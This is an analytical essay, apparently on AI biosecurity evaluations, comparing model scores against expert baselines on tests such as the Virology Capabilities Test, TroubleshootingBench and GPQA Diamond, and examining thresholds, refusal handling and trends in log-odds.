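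Anthropic's threshold no longer distinguishes new Claude models from one another, since even the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it with 26.9%. Anthropic separates the risk that a model helps with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from the risk that it helps with new ones (CB-2). It placed Mythos 5 in CB-1, the default without compelling evidence to the contrary. The VCT score lent "some support" to that decision, as one of several indicators that included exercises with experts.

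To decide whether a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic relies on biological design tasks and on exercises in which experts work with the model, not on the VCT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision that its newest model does not reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision.

In its card for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI concludes that the model offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", meaning little practical help to somebody with training. Taken at face value, the model's VCT score suggests otherwise, since trained virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. A written test may overstate practical help, or the model's score may not be comparable with the virologists', but in either case the VCT is a poor basis for SpaceXAI's conclusion. The card doesn't specify a VCT score that would have put Grok 4.6 over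 the threshold.

xAI's earlier cards made a different argument. They warned that published human baselines probably underestimate experts with experience of the particular problem, and reported that the company had nevertheless added filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. A developer that distrusts a baseline can reasonably choose a higher one. It should then publish the number before it tests the model, so that others can check whether the threshold moves when scores do.

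### What an old threshold is still good for

OpenAI still uses the VCT, even though every new flagship model passes it. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), which covers a life-sciences model, lists the test as "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting".

An unexpectedly low score could mean that a model is refusing to answer, that safety training has removed knowledge, or that the test isn't working properly. While preparing the tests for Mythos 5, Anthropic found tool errors that had affected its earlier evaluations of Opus 4.8. The corrections were very small, but a long series of scores makes larger errors easier to notice.

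The threshold also matters for smaller models and for models whose weights anyone can download. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't add a filter to their copies, as it could to a model it runs on its own computers. It is therefore worth knowing before release whether such a model beats the average virologist, even if the leading models did so years ago.

Developers are adding different kinds of tests for the most capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for evaluations of High biological capability and of Critical capability, the more dangerous level. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes some of the card's exploratory tests. In one, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test.

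Bio-Probe avoids one of the VCT's main uncertainties because its answers come from experiments, not from agreement among a few virologists. A model could get credit for a correct answer that most specialists would miss. But 21 results are too few to separate models that perform similarly, and predicting an experiment's outcome is a different skill from finding out why one failed.

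## Tests built from unpublished protocols and rare knowledge

A model could do well on a public test because it saw the questions, or the papers behind them, in training. OpenAI and SecureBio have tried to rule this out with tests made from material that was never online. Some of these tests use protocols from scientists' own labs, and others cover knowledge that few people have. By 2026 the best models scored above the experts on all of them, although on one test that result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals.

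### TroubleshootingBench

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI showed its testing methods to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the nonprofit evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One of the changes, introduced in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), was a new test called TroubleshootingBench, which is similar to ProtocolQA but free of contamination.

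Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out protocols they had used themselves, with exact steps, equipment and reagents. If a protocol came from a publication, the scientist had to change several steps significantly. The scientists wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question describes a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying out the protocol, such as poor homogenisation (breaking up a sample until it is uniform), and the failure that followed. After independent experts reviewed the questions, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

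For the bacterial transformation described earlier, a question of this kind might describe a student who mixed the bacteria with the plasmid by shaking the tube hard and got very few colonies. Comparing the protocol with a published one wouldn't help, because the temperatures and times are normal. The candidate has to know that bacteria prepared for transformation are fragile. A model can't have memorised this question, but it has probably read somewhere that the cells need gentle handling.

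### When a model first passed the threshold

Twelve other scientists with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold. OpenAI doesn't report the group's mean or median. The median can't be higher than the 80th percentile, so models may have outscored the typical expert well before they passed the threshold.

The date of that crossing is uncertain because OpenAI's 2025 system cards mostly compare the models with one another. The models' scores must fall within the limits below.

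| Date | Model | What OpenAI reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | o3 | Highest score, below the threshold | Below 36.4% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | One point above o3 | Below about 37.4% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Highest if refusals count as wrong | At most 40% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Highest if refusals count as correct | 40% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Three points above GPT-5.1 | At most about 43% |
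| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Higher than GPT-5.6 Sol | Above 48.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Exact score | 48.0% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Exact score | 48.44% |

If refusals count as correct, a model had passed the threshold by November 2025, when OpenAI reported 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If they count as wrong, the crossing came no later than GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It could have come with GPT-5 in August 2025, but only if o3 had missed the threshold by less than a point. (Even then the result would be doubtful, since OpenAI ran GPT-5 at a higher verbosity than its customers could choose, and longer answers can score differently.)

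December 2025 is a reasonable estimate of when models passed the threshold. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 scored three points higher than GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.2 passed if GPT-5.1 had scored more than 33.4%. Otherwise, scores must have risen by more than 11 points in the four months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which is possible but would have been unusually fast.

GPT-6 Astra's score is almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its refusals may hide an improvement. Counting refusals as correct raises Astra's score from 48.44% to 63.46%, so it must have refused about 15% of the questions and scored 57% on the rest. OpenAI attributes large jumps in scores adjusted this way mostly to safety training, which made Astra refuse more often, rather than to greater ability.

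OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, in its past tests, its closed models had not refused questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. By November, which model came first on TroubleshootingBench depended on how refusals were treated. By September 2026, Astra's refusals made a difference of 4 points to its score on ProtocolQA, 7 on the VCT, 15 on TroubleshootingBench and 27 on a set of questions about biological threats.

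### An 80th percentile from twelve people

Like ProtocolQA's threshold, this one depends on the scores of one or two people. Suppose the twelve experts scored as follows, in order:

14, 17, 19, 22, 24, 26, 29, 31, 34, 37, 43 and 52%.

These scores are invented. One common formula puts the 80th percentile at position 1 + 0.8 × 11 = 9.8, which is four-fifths of the way from the ninth score to the tenth:

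34 + 0.8 × (37 − 34) = 36.4%

The threshold could easily have been different.

| Change to the group | 80th percentile |
|---|---|
| None | 36.4% |
| The best expert drops out | 34.0% |
| The worst expert drops out | 37.0% |
| Someone who scores 45% replaces the expert on 26% | 41.8% |
| Someone who scores 25% replaces the expert on 43% | 33.4% |
| Same experts, another common formula | 39.4% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score of 40% would be below the threshold in one of these cases, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 48.0% would be above it in all of them. We can therefore be fairly confident that models have crossed the threshold for this kind of group, but not about when they first did.

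Comparing models with the best fifth of all such scientists is harder. If the twelve were a random sample, there would be a 7% chance (0.8^12) that all of them scored below the profession's true 80th percentile. There would be a 91% chance that the 80th percentile lies between the seventh-lowest score and the highest, or 29% to 52% in this example. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is inside that range.

The comparison with a typical scientist is safer. The profession's median has a 96% chance of lying between the third and tenth scores, which are 19% and 37% in the example, and 48% is well above that range.

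The models' scores are uncertain too. On 156 questions, a score of 48% has a standard error of 4 points if the questions are independent. They aren't quite independent, because three questions share each protocol and one mistake about the protocol may lead to three wrong answers. A correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same protocol would raise the standard error to about 5 points. OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals can understate the uncertainty on very small tests because they cover only the variation between runs. SecureBio's margins also cover only that variation.

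### The Gryphon Scientific questions

OpenAI's other unpublished test has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. OpenAI wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a company that had worked with dangerous biological agents for national security purposes. The questions cover every stage of creating a biological threat and focus on the points where a lack of tacit knowledge would hold somebody back. To answer some of them, a person might have to track down a paper's authors and ask.

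OpenAI's threshold is the experts' consensus score of 80%, which means their most common answer disagreed with the answer key on 12 questions. Most of the experts could have missed questions this obscure, but the key may also be wrong on some of the 12. The experts' 80th percentile score was much lower, at 63%.

All the models OpenAI tested in August 2025 scored above the 80th percentile of experts, but none beat the expert consensus. Since then, results have depended on models' refusals to answer.

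| Date | Model | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | o3 | Between 63% and 80% | Not stated |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77% | Above 80% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Between 63% and 80% | 83.3% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 65% | 83.8% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Not stated | Above 84.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Not stated | 84.1% |
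| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 90.0% |

OpenAI's models' adjusted scores on these questions rose between November 2025 and September 2026, while their unadjusted scores fell. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* explains that GPT-5.4's bar in one chart is low because the chart does not account for refusals.

Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, answered 6 wrongly and refused 16. OpenAI counts a partial answer as a refusal if the model held back for safety reasons. Those 16 questions decide whether Astra passed:

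| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score | Against the 80th percentile (63%) | Against the consensus (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 38/60 | 63% | About level | Below |
| Replaced by blind guesses | (38 + 4)/60 | 70% | Above | Below |
| Left out | 38/44 | 86% | Above | Above |
| Correct | (38 + 16)/60 | 90% | Above | Above |

Astra would have needed to answer 11 of the 16 refused questions correctly, or 69%, to score above the consensus. It got 86% of the other questions right, so it probably could have done so unless the refused ones were much harder. They may have been, because a model tends to refuse the questions closest to real misuse, and OpenAI has filtered some material of that kind out of the training data of at least one model family, gpt-oss.

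GPT-5.4's result was even closer to the 80% threshold. It scored 65% if refusals count as wrong, 83.8% if they count as correct, and 80.0% (65/81.2) if they are left out.

A helpful-only version of Astra could resolve this by answering all 60 questions. OpenAI used such a version for the tests of more advanced biological design in the same system card, but it doesn't report that version's score on the Gryphon questions. The adjusted score was enough for OpenAI's precautionary decision to treat Astra as highly capable in biology, but it is weak evidence of what the model knows.

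OpenAI is considering retiring both the Gryphon questions and TroubleshootingBench. It suspects they may be saturated, partly because the GPT-5.6 models scored lower than GPT-5.5 on both, though it says the differences could be noise. This is plausible for the Gryphon questions. There are only 60 of them, so adjusted scores of 83% and 84% are too close to tell apart, and a score of 90% leaves only six questions to improve on.

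The case for retiring TroubleshootingBench is weaker, because the leading models still miss about half the marks. Unless many of its rubrics are faulty, a better model should score much higher. TroubleshootingBench and the other candidate for retirement are the only two of OpenAI's four wet-lab tests that it built specifically to avoid contamination. If OpenAI drops both without replacing them, its remaining tests will be the VCT, which SecureBio shares on request, and ProtocolQA, which is based on published protocols.

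### SecureBio's companion tests

SecureBio has made three further tests to accompany the VCT. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes them as non-public.

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory, including bacterial transformation. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with a few groups of viruses that experts considered especially open to misuse. Both use the VCT's multi-select format but have no images, so a model can't lose marks by misreading a photograph.

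World-Class Bio (WCB) has 96 open-ended questions about rare knowledge, such as how a specialised biological mechanism works or what a finding in one species implies for another. According to SecureBio, only a handful of world-class experts know the answers. The rubrics list points that an answer must contain and points that it must not, so a model that hedges by listing every possible explanation can lose marks.

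The table shows SecureBio's results for OpenAI's models. The scores for 2026 leave out refused questions.

| | MBCT | HPCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experts' average* | *32.4%* | *30.8%* | *Not reported* |
| o3 | 49.2% | 58.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 60% | 66.5% | About 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 65.9% | 61.6% |

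On the MBCT and HPCT, as on the VCT, each expert answered questions chosen to suit them. In 2025, o3 and GPT-5 already scored well above the experts' averages on both tests. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on both. On WCB, only the expert mentioned earlier who had answered two questions matched or beat GPT-5.5. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then outscored every expert on all three tests.

The models' lead extends to everyday laboratory methods. GPT-5.5 scored 24 points more than the experts on the MBCT, although its own score was eight points lower than on the HPCT and the experts' was slightly higher. Perhaps the viruses in the HPCT have an unusually large literature for a model to learn from, or its questions are easier for other reasons.

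Some models that anyone can download, and whose use no company can monitor or restrict, also score high. Meta found that one of them, its Code World Model, which was made for writing software, roughly matched the experts on the HPCT. Other open models did at least as well.

GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions on the MBCT, 0.1% of those on the HPCT and 4.9% of those on WCB. SecureBio tested it with OpenAI's separate biology filter switched off, so a customer would probably have received fewer answers.

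Other models refused far more questions. Claude Opus 4 declined more than half of the MBCT and over 90% of the HPCT, and GPT-5.4 declined 35% of the HPCT. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Opus 4's higher score means very little, because the few HPCT questions it answered are unlikely to be typical of the test.

Moderate refusal rates can also change which of two models ranks higher. On WCB, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest.

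| Treatment of refusals on WCB | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out (SecureBio's method) | 57.2% | 53.2% |
| Wrong | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Correct (OpenAI's method) | 64.0% | 55.5% |

GPT-5.5 is ahead only if refusals count as wrong. All three results are compatible with the two models knowing about the same amount.

A helpful-only model avoids this problem but may introduce another. In 2025, SecureBio tested GPT-5 and o3 alongside helpful-only versions of each, and OpenAI published the results.

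| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3 | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| HPCT | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| WCB | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% |

The ordinary models rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could raise scores only slightly. On the HPCT, the helpful-only versions scored 11 and 12 points lower than the ordinary models. Some of the difference may be because the versions came from different stages of development, but the extra training to remove refusals may also have made the models less knowledgeable or less careful. A helpful-only score is therefore not necessarily the upper limit of what a model can do.

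SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on WCB in April 2026, but in July OpenAI reported a SecureBio score of 59.7% for the same model. The April figure is for a pre-release version, which may explain the gap, as could a change in the grading. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by about 15 points compared with the April figure, or about 9 compared with the July figure.

WCB scores are also uncertain because the test has only 96 questions, which gives a score near 60% a standard error of 5 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which might reflect a real decline, differences in refusals, or chance. Neither problem undermines the finding that models outscore the experts on the MBCT and HPCT, where the gaps are above 20 points.

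### Tests closer to everyday research

All these tests use problems that an expert chose or invented, though newer ones are designed to be closer to actual research work. LifeSciBench, by Liu and colleagues, covers seven kinds of research task, including the design and improvement of laboratory protocols. Experts wrote the tasks, and models answer in free text. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) praises the test's quality checks but notes that the changes an expert thinks of may differ from those that laboratories actually make.

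Even GPT-Rosalind-5.5 missed more than a third of the marks on OpenAI's test of real protocol changes, mentioned earlier. The test has no expert score, so we can't tell whether scientists would do better.

### How much memorisation can explain

Contamination could raise a score if a model remembers the test's own questions and answers, or the publication on which a question is based. The unpublished tests make the first very unlikely and the second harder.

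If memorisation were the main reason for high scores, models should do much worse on unpublished questions than on similar published ones. OpenAI's o3 took tests of both kinds in two formats:

| Format | Published protocols | Unpublished material |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 78% (ProtocolQA) | Between 63% and 80% (Gryphon questions) |
| Free text | Below 42% (ProtocolQA) | Below 36.4% (TroubleshootingBench) |

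On ProtocolQA, o3 scored at least 36 points lower with free-text answers than with multiple choice. The difference between scores on published and unpublished multiple-choice questions was at most 15 points, and may have been zero. These tests also differ in difficulty, so the table can't isolate the effect of publication, but it suggests that the format matters more.

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, even though it had probably read many of ProtocolQA's protocols. The result is more surprising because ProtocolQA's errors are meant to be egregious and TroubleshootingBench's subtle, so ProtocolQA should have been easier even without memorisation.

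The model's lead over the experts on the unpublished protocols is weaker evidence. Scientists also remember common protocols, so moving to unfamiliar ones may have lowered their scores more than the model's.

In earlier tests, two small models did about as well on WMDP's private questions as on its public ones, which also counts against memorisation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the VCT and 57.7% on a version called VCT-v2. If VCT-v2 consists largely of new questions, the similar scores are further evidence against memorisation, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the system card how the two versions differ.

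Ho and Berg observe that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk saturated quickly. The Gryphon questions, which are not public, behaved in much the same way, so contamination alone probably doesn't explain the high scores. Models seem able to reach them when a test has four answer options and covers a fixed body of knowledge.

An unpublished test can lose its value in other ways. A developer can train a model on similar problems, as OpenAI did when it added data on debugging protocols to its private version of gpt-oss-120b. That model still scored below the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, so such training does not guarantee reaching it. Questions also pass through a developer's computers whenever an outside group tests a model there, and SecureBio depends on developers to keep them out of later training data. There is no sign that any have leaked.

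A more basic limit is that the answer to an unpublished question may already be published. Models score above 60% on WCB, so its answers can't be known only to a handful of specialists. The facts must be scattered through the literature, or models must be able to work them out from other published facts. TroubleshootingBench has a similar limit, because its unpublished protocols rely on the same chemistry as public ones.

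This kind of learning isn't contamination in any useful sense, because the test is supposed to measure how well someone can apply wide reading to an unfamiliar protocol. The unpublished tests therefore support the view that memorised questions account for little of models' lead over experts on written troubleshooting questions. They give less reason to trust the older public exams, where a few recalled answers could easily decide which of two models near the maximum score ranks higher.

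## When models passed experts, compared with general science exams

A model outscored the median virologist on the VCT about seven months before any model outscored people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond. This order is surprising because the VCT covers practical problems that researchers seldom write about, whereas GPQA Diamond is a general science exam. But the order depends a lot on which experts serve as the baseline, and models have since improved faster on GPQA Diamond than on the VCT.

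### The crossings in order

Three of the cases below in which models passed experts come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. The institute is a UK government body set up in 2023. The report gives approximate dates and doesn't name the models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to 18 December 2025.

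| Release date | Test | Expert baseline | First model above it | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | MMLU | 95th percentile, partly guessed (89.8%) | Gemini Ultra | December 2023 |
| Early 2024 | Institute's biology questions | PhD-level experts (38%) | Not named | December 2025 |
| February 2024 | VCT | Median virologist | Gemini 1.5 Pro | April 2025 |
| Mid-2024 | Institute's troubleshooting questions | Experts (44% in biology, 38% in chemistry) | Not named | December 2025 |
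| September 2024 | GPQA Diamond | OpenAI's recruits with PhDs (just under 70%) | o1-preview | September 2024 |
| December 2024 | VCT | 80% of virologists | o1 | April 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | Institute's troubleshooting with images | Experts (42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks) | Not named | December 2025 |
| About December 2025 | TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile (36.4%) | Probably GPT-5.2 | By July 2026 |
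| Early 2026 | VCT | Every virologist | Gemini 3.1 Pro | By April 2026 |
| By June 2026 | ProtocolQA, free text | Median scientist (42%) | GPT-5.6 Sol or an earlier model | July 2026 |
| Not by September 2026 | ProtocolQA, free text | 80th percentile (54%) | None | – |

For MMLU and GPQA Diamond, developers could announce that a model had passed experts when they released it, because the test and a human score already existed. This was not possible for the VCT. Jasper Götting, who co-led the work on it, did not join SecureBio until spring 2024, according to Ben Mueller's part of Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. Gemini 1.5 Pro was already out by then. *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, dates the news of the VCT result to 22 April 2025, fourteen months after the model's release.

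The long delay in the AI Security Institute's results may have a different cause. The institute has tested models since November 2023, so it could have known in 2024 that a model had outscored its biology experts but not published the result. Ho and Berg noted in June 2025 that outside testers generally evaluate models less often than developers do, may lack access before release, and sometimes don't disclose which models they tested.

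### How firm the February 2024 date is

In its announcement, SecureBio names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the first model to beat the median virologist but doesn't give the model's score or specify which version it tested. Google released updates under the same name later in 2024, and SecureBio must have run its test some time after the original February release. If it tested an update, the original version might not have beaten the median virologist.

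In a talk, Cai names a different model, GPT-4o, as matching the median virologist. The two accounts are compatible because GPT-4o came out in May 2024, three months after Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Cai doesn't describe it as the first to do so.

Even if the February date is wrong, a model had probably passed the median virologist by June 2024, three months before o1-preview. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%. GPT-4o outscored about half of the virologists with 18.8%, and GPT-4.5 Preview outscored 61% of them with 28.3%, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very likely above the median.

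The AI Security Institute's results also support an early date. Its biology test has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, computational tools and general knowledge. The experts had PhDs in relevant topics or equivalent professional experience. A model first outscored them at the beginning of 2024. In another part of the same work, a model first passed experts on common troubleshooting problems in the middle of that year. The institute wrote its own questions and recruited its own experts, so an oddity in how SecureBio built the VCT can't explain both results.

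### Different experts, different dates

SecureBio published the share of virologists that each model outscored, which makes it possible to date several crossings on the same test.

| Baseline on the VCT | First model known to pass it | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 |
| Mean score (22.1%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version (26.9%), or an earlier model | By June 2024 |
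| OpenAI's threshold (31%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version (33.6%) | October 2024 |
| 80% of virologists | o1 (outscored 89%) | December 2024 |
| 90% of virologists | o3 (outscored 94%) | April 2025 |
| Every virologist | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 |

Models took about two years to get from the middle of the expert group to the top. Two rows are meant to represent roughly the same standard, because OpenAI uses 31% as its estimate of the 80th percentile. Their dates are two months apart, and a model that SecureBio didn't test may have passed either threshold sooner.

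The date in the last row depends on how many virologists took part. Suppose a model outscores 94% of all virologists, the share o3 outscored in SecureBio's sample. It would have an 11% chance of outscoring all 36 virologists in a random group (0.94^36), but a 48% chance of outscoring all 12 in a smaller one (0.94^12). If SecureBio's group had been as small as the one behind TroubleshootingBench, it might well have announced in April 2025 that o3 had beaten every expert. Had it tested several hundred virologists, there might still be no model that had outscored them all.

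The VCT was also the last of SecureBio's four knowledge tests on which an OpenAI model reached a perfect percentile. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 was the first to do so, and describes its perfect percentile on the other three tests as consistent with earlier OpenAI models.

GPQA Diamond's three expert figures are averages for different groups of people, not percentiles within one group, and models passed all three between September 2024 and April 2025. The model o1 passed the second figure, 74%, and also outscored 80% of the virologists on the VCT, while o3 passed the third, 81.3%, and outscored 90% of the virologists. Models passed experts earlier on the VCT than on GPQA Diamond only when the comparison is with an ordinary expert.

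MMLU's expert baseline is the 95th percentile, and the head start disappears when the same standard is applied to the VCT. On the VCT, o3 outscored 34 of the 36 virologists, one fewer than it needed to outscore 95% of them. By that standard, models passed the VCT's experts at least sixteen months after they passed MMLU's.

### Two ways of measuring a lead

A crossing date doesn't show how far ahead of the experts a model is, or how fast it is moving. One way to measure the lead is to normalise the score to the experts':

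(*m* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *m* is the model's score and *e* the experts', both as fractions. The result is 0 for a model that is level with the experts and 1 for a perfect score. For o3 on the VCT, it is (0.438 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221) = 0.28, so o3 had covered 28% of the distance between the average virologist and a perfect score.

The UK AI Security Institute reports a different measure, which seems to be the lead as a share of the experts' own score, (*m* − *e*) / *e*. It found that the best systems in 2025 scored almost 90% higher than experts on troubleshooting. With experts at 44%, the models must have scored about 83%, for a normalised score of 0.70. On the VCT, o3 scored 98% higher than the virologists, but its normalised score was only 0.28 because it answered less than half of the test correctly.

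Normalised scores are still awkward for measuring pace, because a gain of five points is usually harder to achieve at 90% than at 50%. Log-odds allow for this. The odds of a correct answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor, so going from 50% to 73% is as much progress as going from 73% to 88%.

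### The pace on the VCT and GPQA Diamond

Three scores on the VCT span almost two years:

- October 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33.6%, log-odds −0.68
- April 2025: o3, 43.8%, log-odds −0.25
- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, 58%, log-odds 0.32

Scores rose by 0.43 in the first six months and by 0.57 in the next seventeen, so the average monthly gain fell by about half, from 0.072 to 0.034.

The last figure is the least certain. OpenAI has published scores of both 57.8% and 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra, and the lower one would reduce the second gain to 0.48. Leaving out the questions that the model refused would raise its score to 60% and the gain to 0.65. The pace falls by about half or more in every case. (Some Grok models have higher scores, but these are probably not comparable with the others.)

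The same calculation gives a different result for GPQA Diamond. In October 2024, the best score by a released model was o1-preview's 73.3%. By April 2025 o3 had reached 84.1%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3%. In log-odds, these scores are 1.01, 1.67 and 3.26, so the gains were 0.66 in six months and 1.59 in the next seventeen. The monthly gain hardly changed, going from 0.11 to 0.09. From April 2025 onwards, the comparison uses the same two models for both tests, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference between the tests.

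The next table shows the models' lead over experts on each date, using expert baselines of 22.1% on the VCT and 70% on GPQA Diamond. The lead in log-odds is the model's log-odds minus the experts'.

| | October 2024 | April 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normalised score** | | | |
| VCT | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Lead in log-odds** | | | |
| VCT | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.58 |
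| GPQA Diamond | 0.16 | 0.82 | 2.41 |

Models passed experts on the VCT earlier, but by September 2026 their lead was larger on GPQA Diamond. In April 2025, the lead was already larger on GPQA Diamond by normalised score, but still larger on the VCT by log-odds. Using the strictest expert score for GPQA Diamond, 81.3% instead of 70%, reduces the latest log-odds lead on that test to 1.79, which is still more than the 1.58 on the VCT.

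### How far to trust the comparison

The slowdown on the VCT may be partly noise. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the drop in monthly pace is 0.038 with a standard error of 0.033. The true standard error is probably smaller, because all three models answered the same questions, so some of the error from SecureBio's choice of questions cancels out. Starting from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives somewhat stronger evidence of a slowdown. Scores rose by 0.75 in the ten months from then until April 2025, or 0.075 a month, so the fast period was not just the result of one model's lucky score.

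Gains on GPQA Diamond are hard to interpret near the top of the scale. At about 96%, one more correct answer out of 198 adds about 0.15 to the log-odds, compared with 0.04 at o3's level. One more correct answer on VCT adds about 0.01 at 58%. If around 16 of GPQA Diamond's questions are invalid, as Epoch AI has estimated, then part of the gain since April 2025 comes from matching the answer key on questions that have no proper answer. These problems affect the comparison up to April 2025 much less. GPQA Diamond scores rose faster in that period too, but chance could explain the difference.

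Log-odds also assume that a perfect candidate would score 100%. If errors in the answer key limit scores to some lower ceiling *c*, the formula becomes ln(*p* / (*c* − *p*)). In the earlier example, a key that is wrong about one statement in 20 put the ceiling for the VCT at 77%. The two gains would then be 0.53 and 0.84, which is still a slowdown. The pace would have stayed constant only if the ceiling were about 61%, which would require an implausibly bad answer key.

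*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) estimates the ceiling from the data. It takes the best score to date on each of 14 benchmarks, from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and tests whether a straight line or one of two S-shaped curves fits best. Scores kept rising on every benchmark, but each passed 90% at a different time. Such a fit would be meaningless for the VCT because it has only three data points.

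A deeper difficulty is that tests respond differently to the same improvement in a model. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, starts from an equation like this one:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*(*C* − *d*)

Here *C* is the model's general capability, *d* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. If *C* increases by 1, the log-odds increase by *a*, which might be 0.5 on one test and 1.5 on another. A test whose questions are about equally hard tends to have a high *a*, because a model that can answer one of them can soon answer most of the others. GPQA Diamond's faster pace therefore doesn't prove that models have improved more at science exams than at virology.

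GPQA Diamond gained 1.5 times as much as the VCT up to April 2025 and 2.8 times as much afterwards. This ratio should have stayed the same if *a* was fixed and both tests measured the same capability. This could mean that models' practical virology has fallen behind their general ability, but the VCT's gain of 0.43 in the first period has a standard error of about 0.16, so the change in the ratio could easily be due to chance.

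A broader set of biology tests would give a better answer. SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, built with Epoch AI's method, on a dashboard that covers nine developers and more than three years. SecureBio runs every model with identical settings, which avoids the differences in developers' testing methods that make many VCT scores hard to compare. Plotting this index beside Epoch AI's general one would show whether progress in biology has kept up with general progress, while relying much less on any single test.

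### What independent trend studies found

The AI Security Institute's biology questions provide a rough check on how quickly VCT scores rose. In 2022, models scored 40% below the institute's experts, and by 2025 the best scored 60% above them. The experts scored 38%, so the models' scores were about 23% and 61%. That is a gain of 1.66 in log-odds over roughly three years, or 0.55 a year. VCT scores rose by 0.59 a year between June 2024 and September 2026, and GPQA Diamond scores by 1.17 a year from October 2024.

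Models improved at nearly the same pace on the institute's open-ended questions as on the VCT's multi-select ones, so the VCT's format is unlikely to explain the slower progress on it. However, the two periods differ, and the institute's figures are too approximate to show whether progress on its test slowed after April 2025.

Models passed the institute's experts later in chemistry than in biology. The experts scored 48% on the chemistry questions, ten points more than on the biology questions. The institute's estimate that performance in some areas doubles every eight months is based on the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, not on results in biology or chemistry.

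Ho and Berg's analysis for Epoch AI covers more tests but gives less exact dates. They plotted scores on eleven tests, including the biology questions from MMLU and GPQA, several parts of LAB-Bench, and tests about research papers. Models overtook the experts between early 2023 and June 2025. The VCT crossing in February 2024 falls near the middle of that period, so it was not especially early for a biology test. It looks early mainly when compared with GPQA Diamond, whose overall score depends more on physics and chemistry than on biology.

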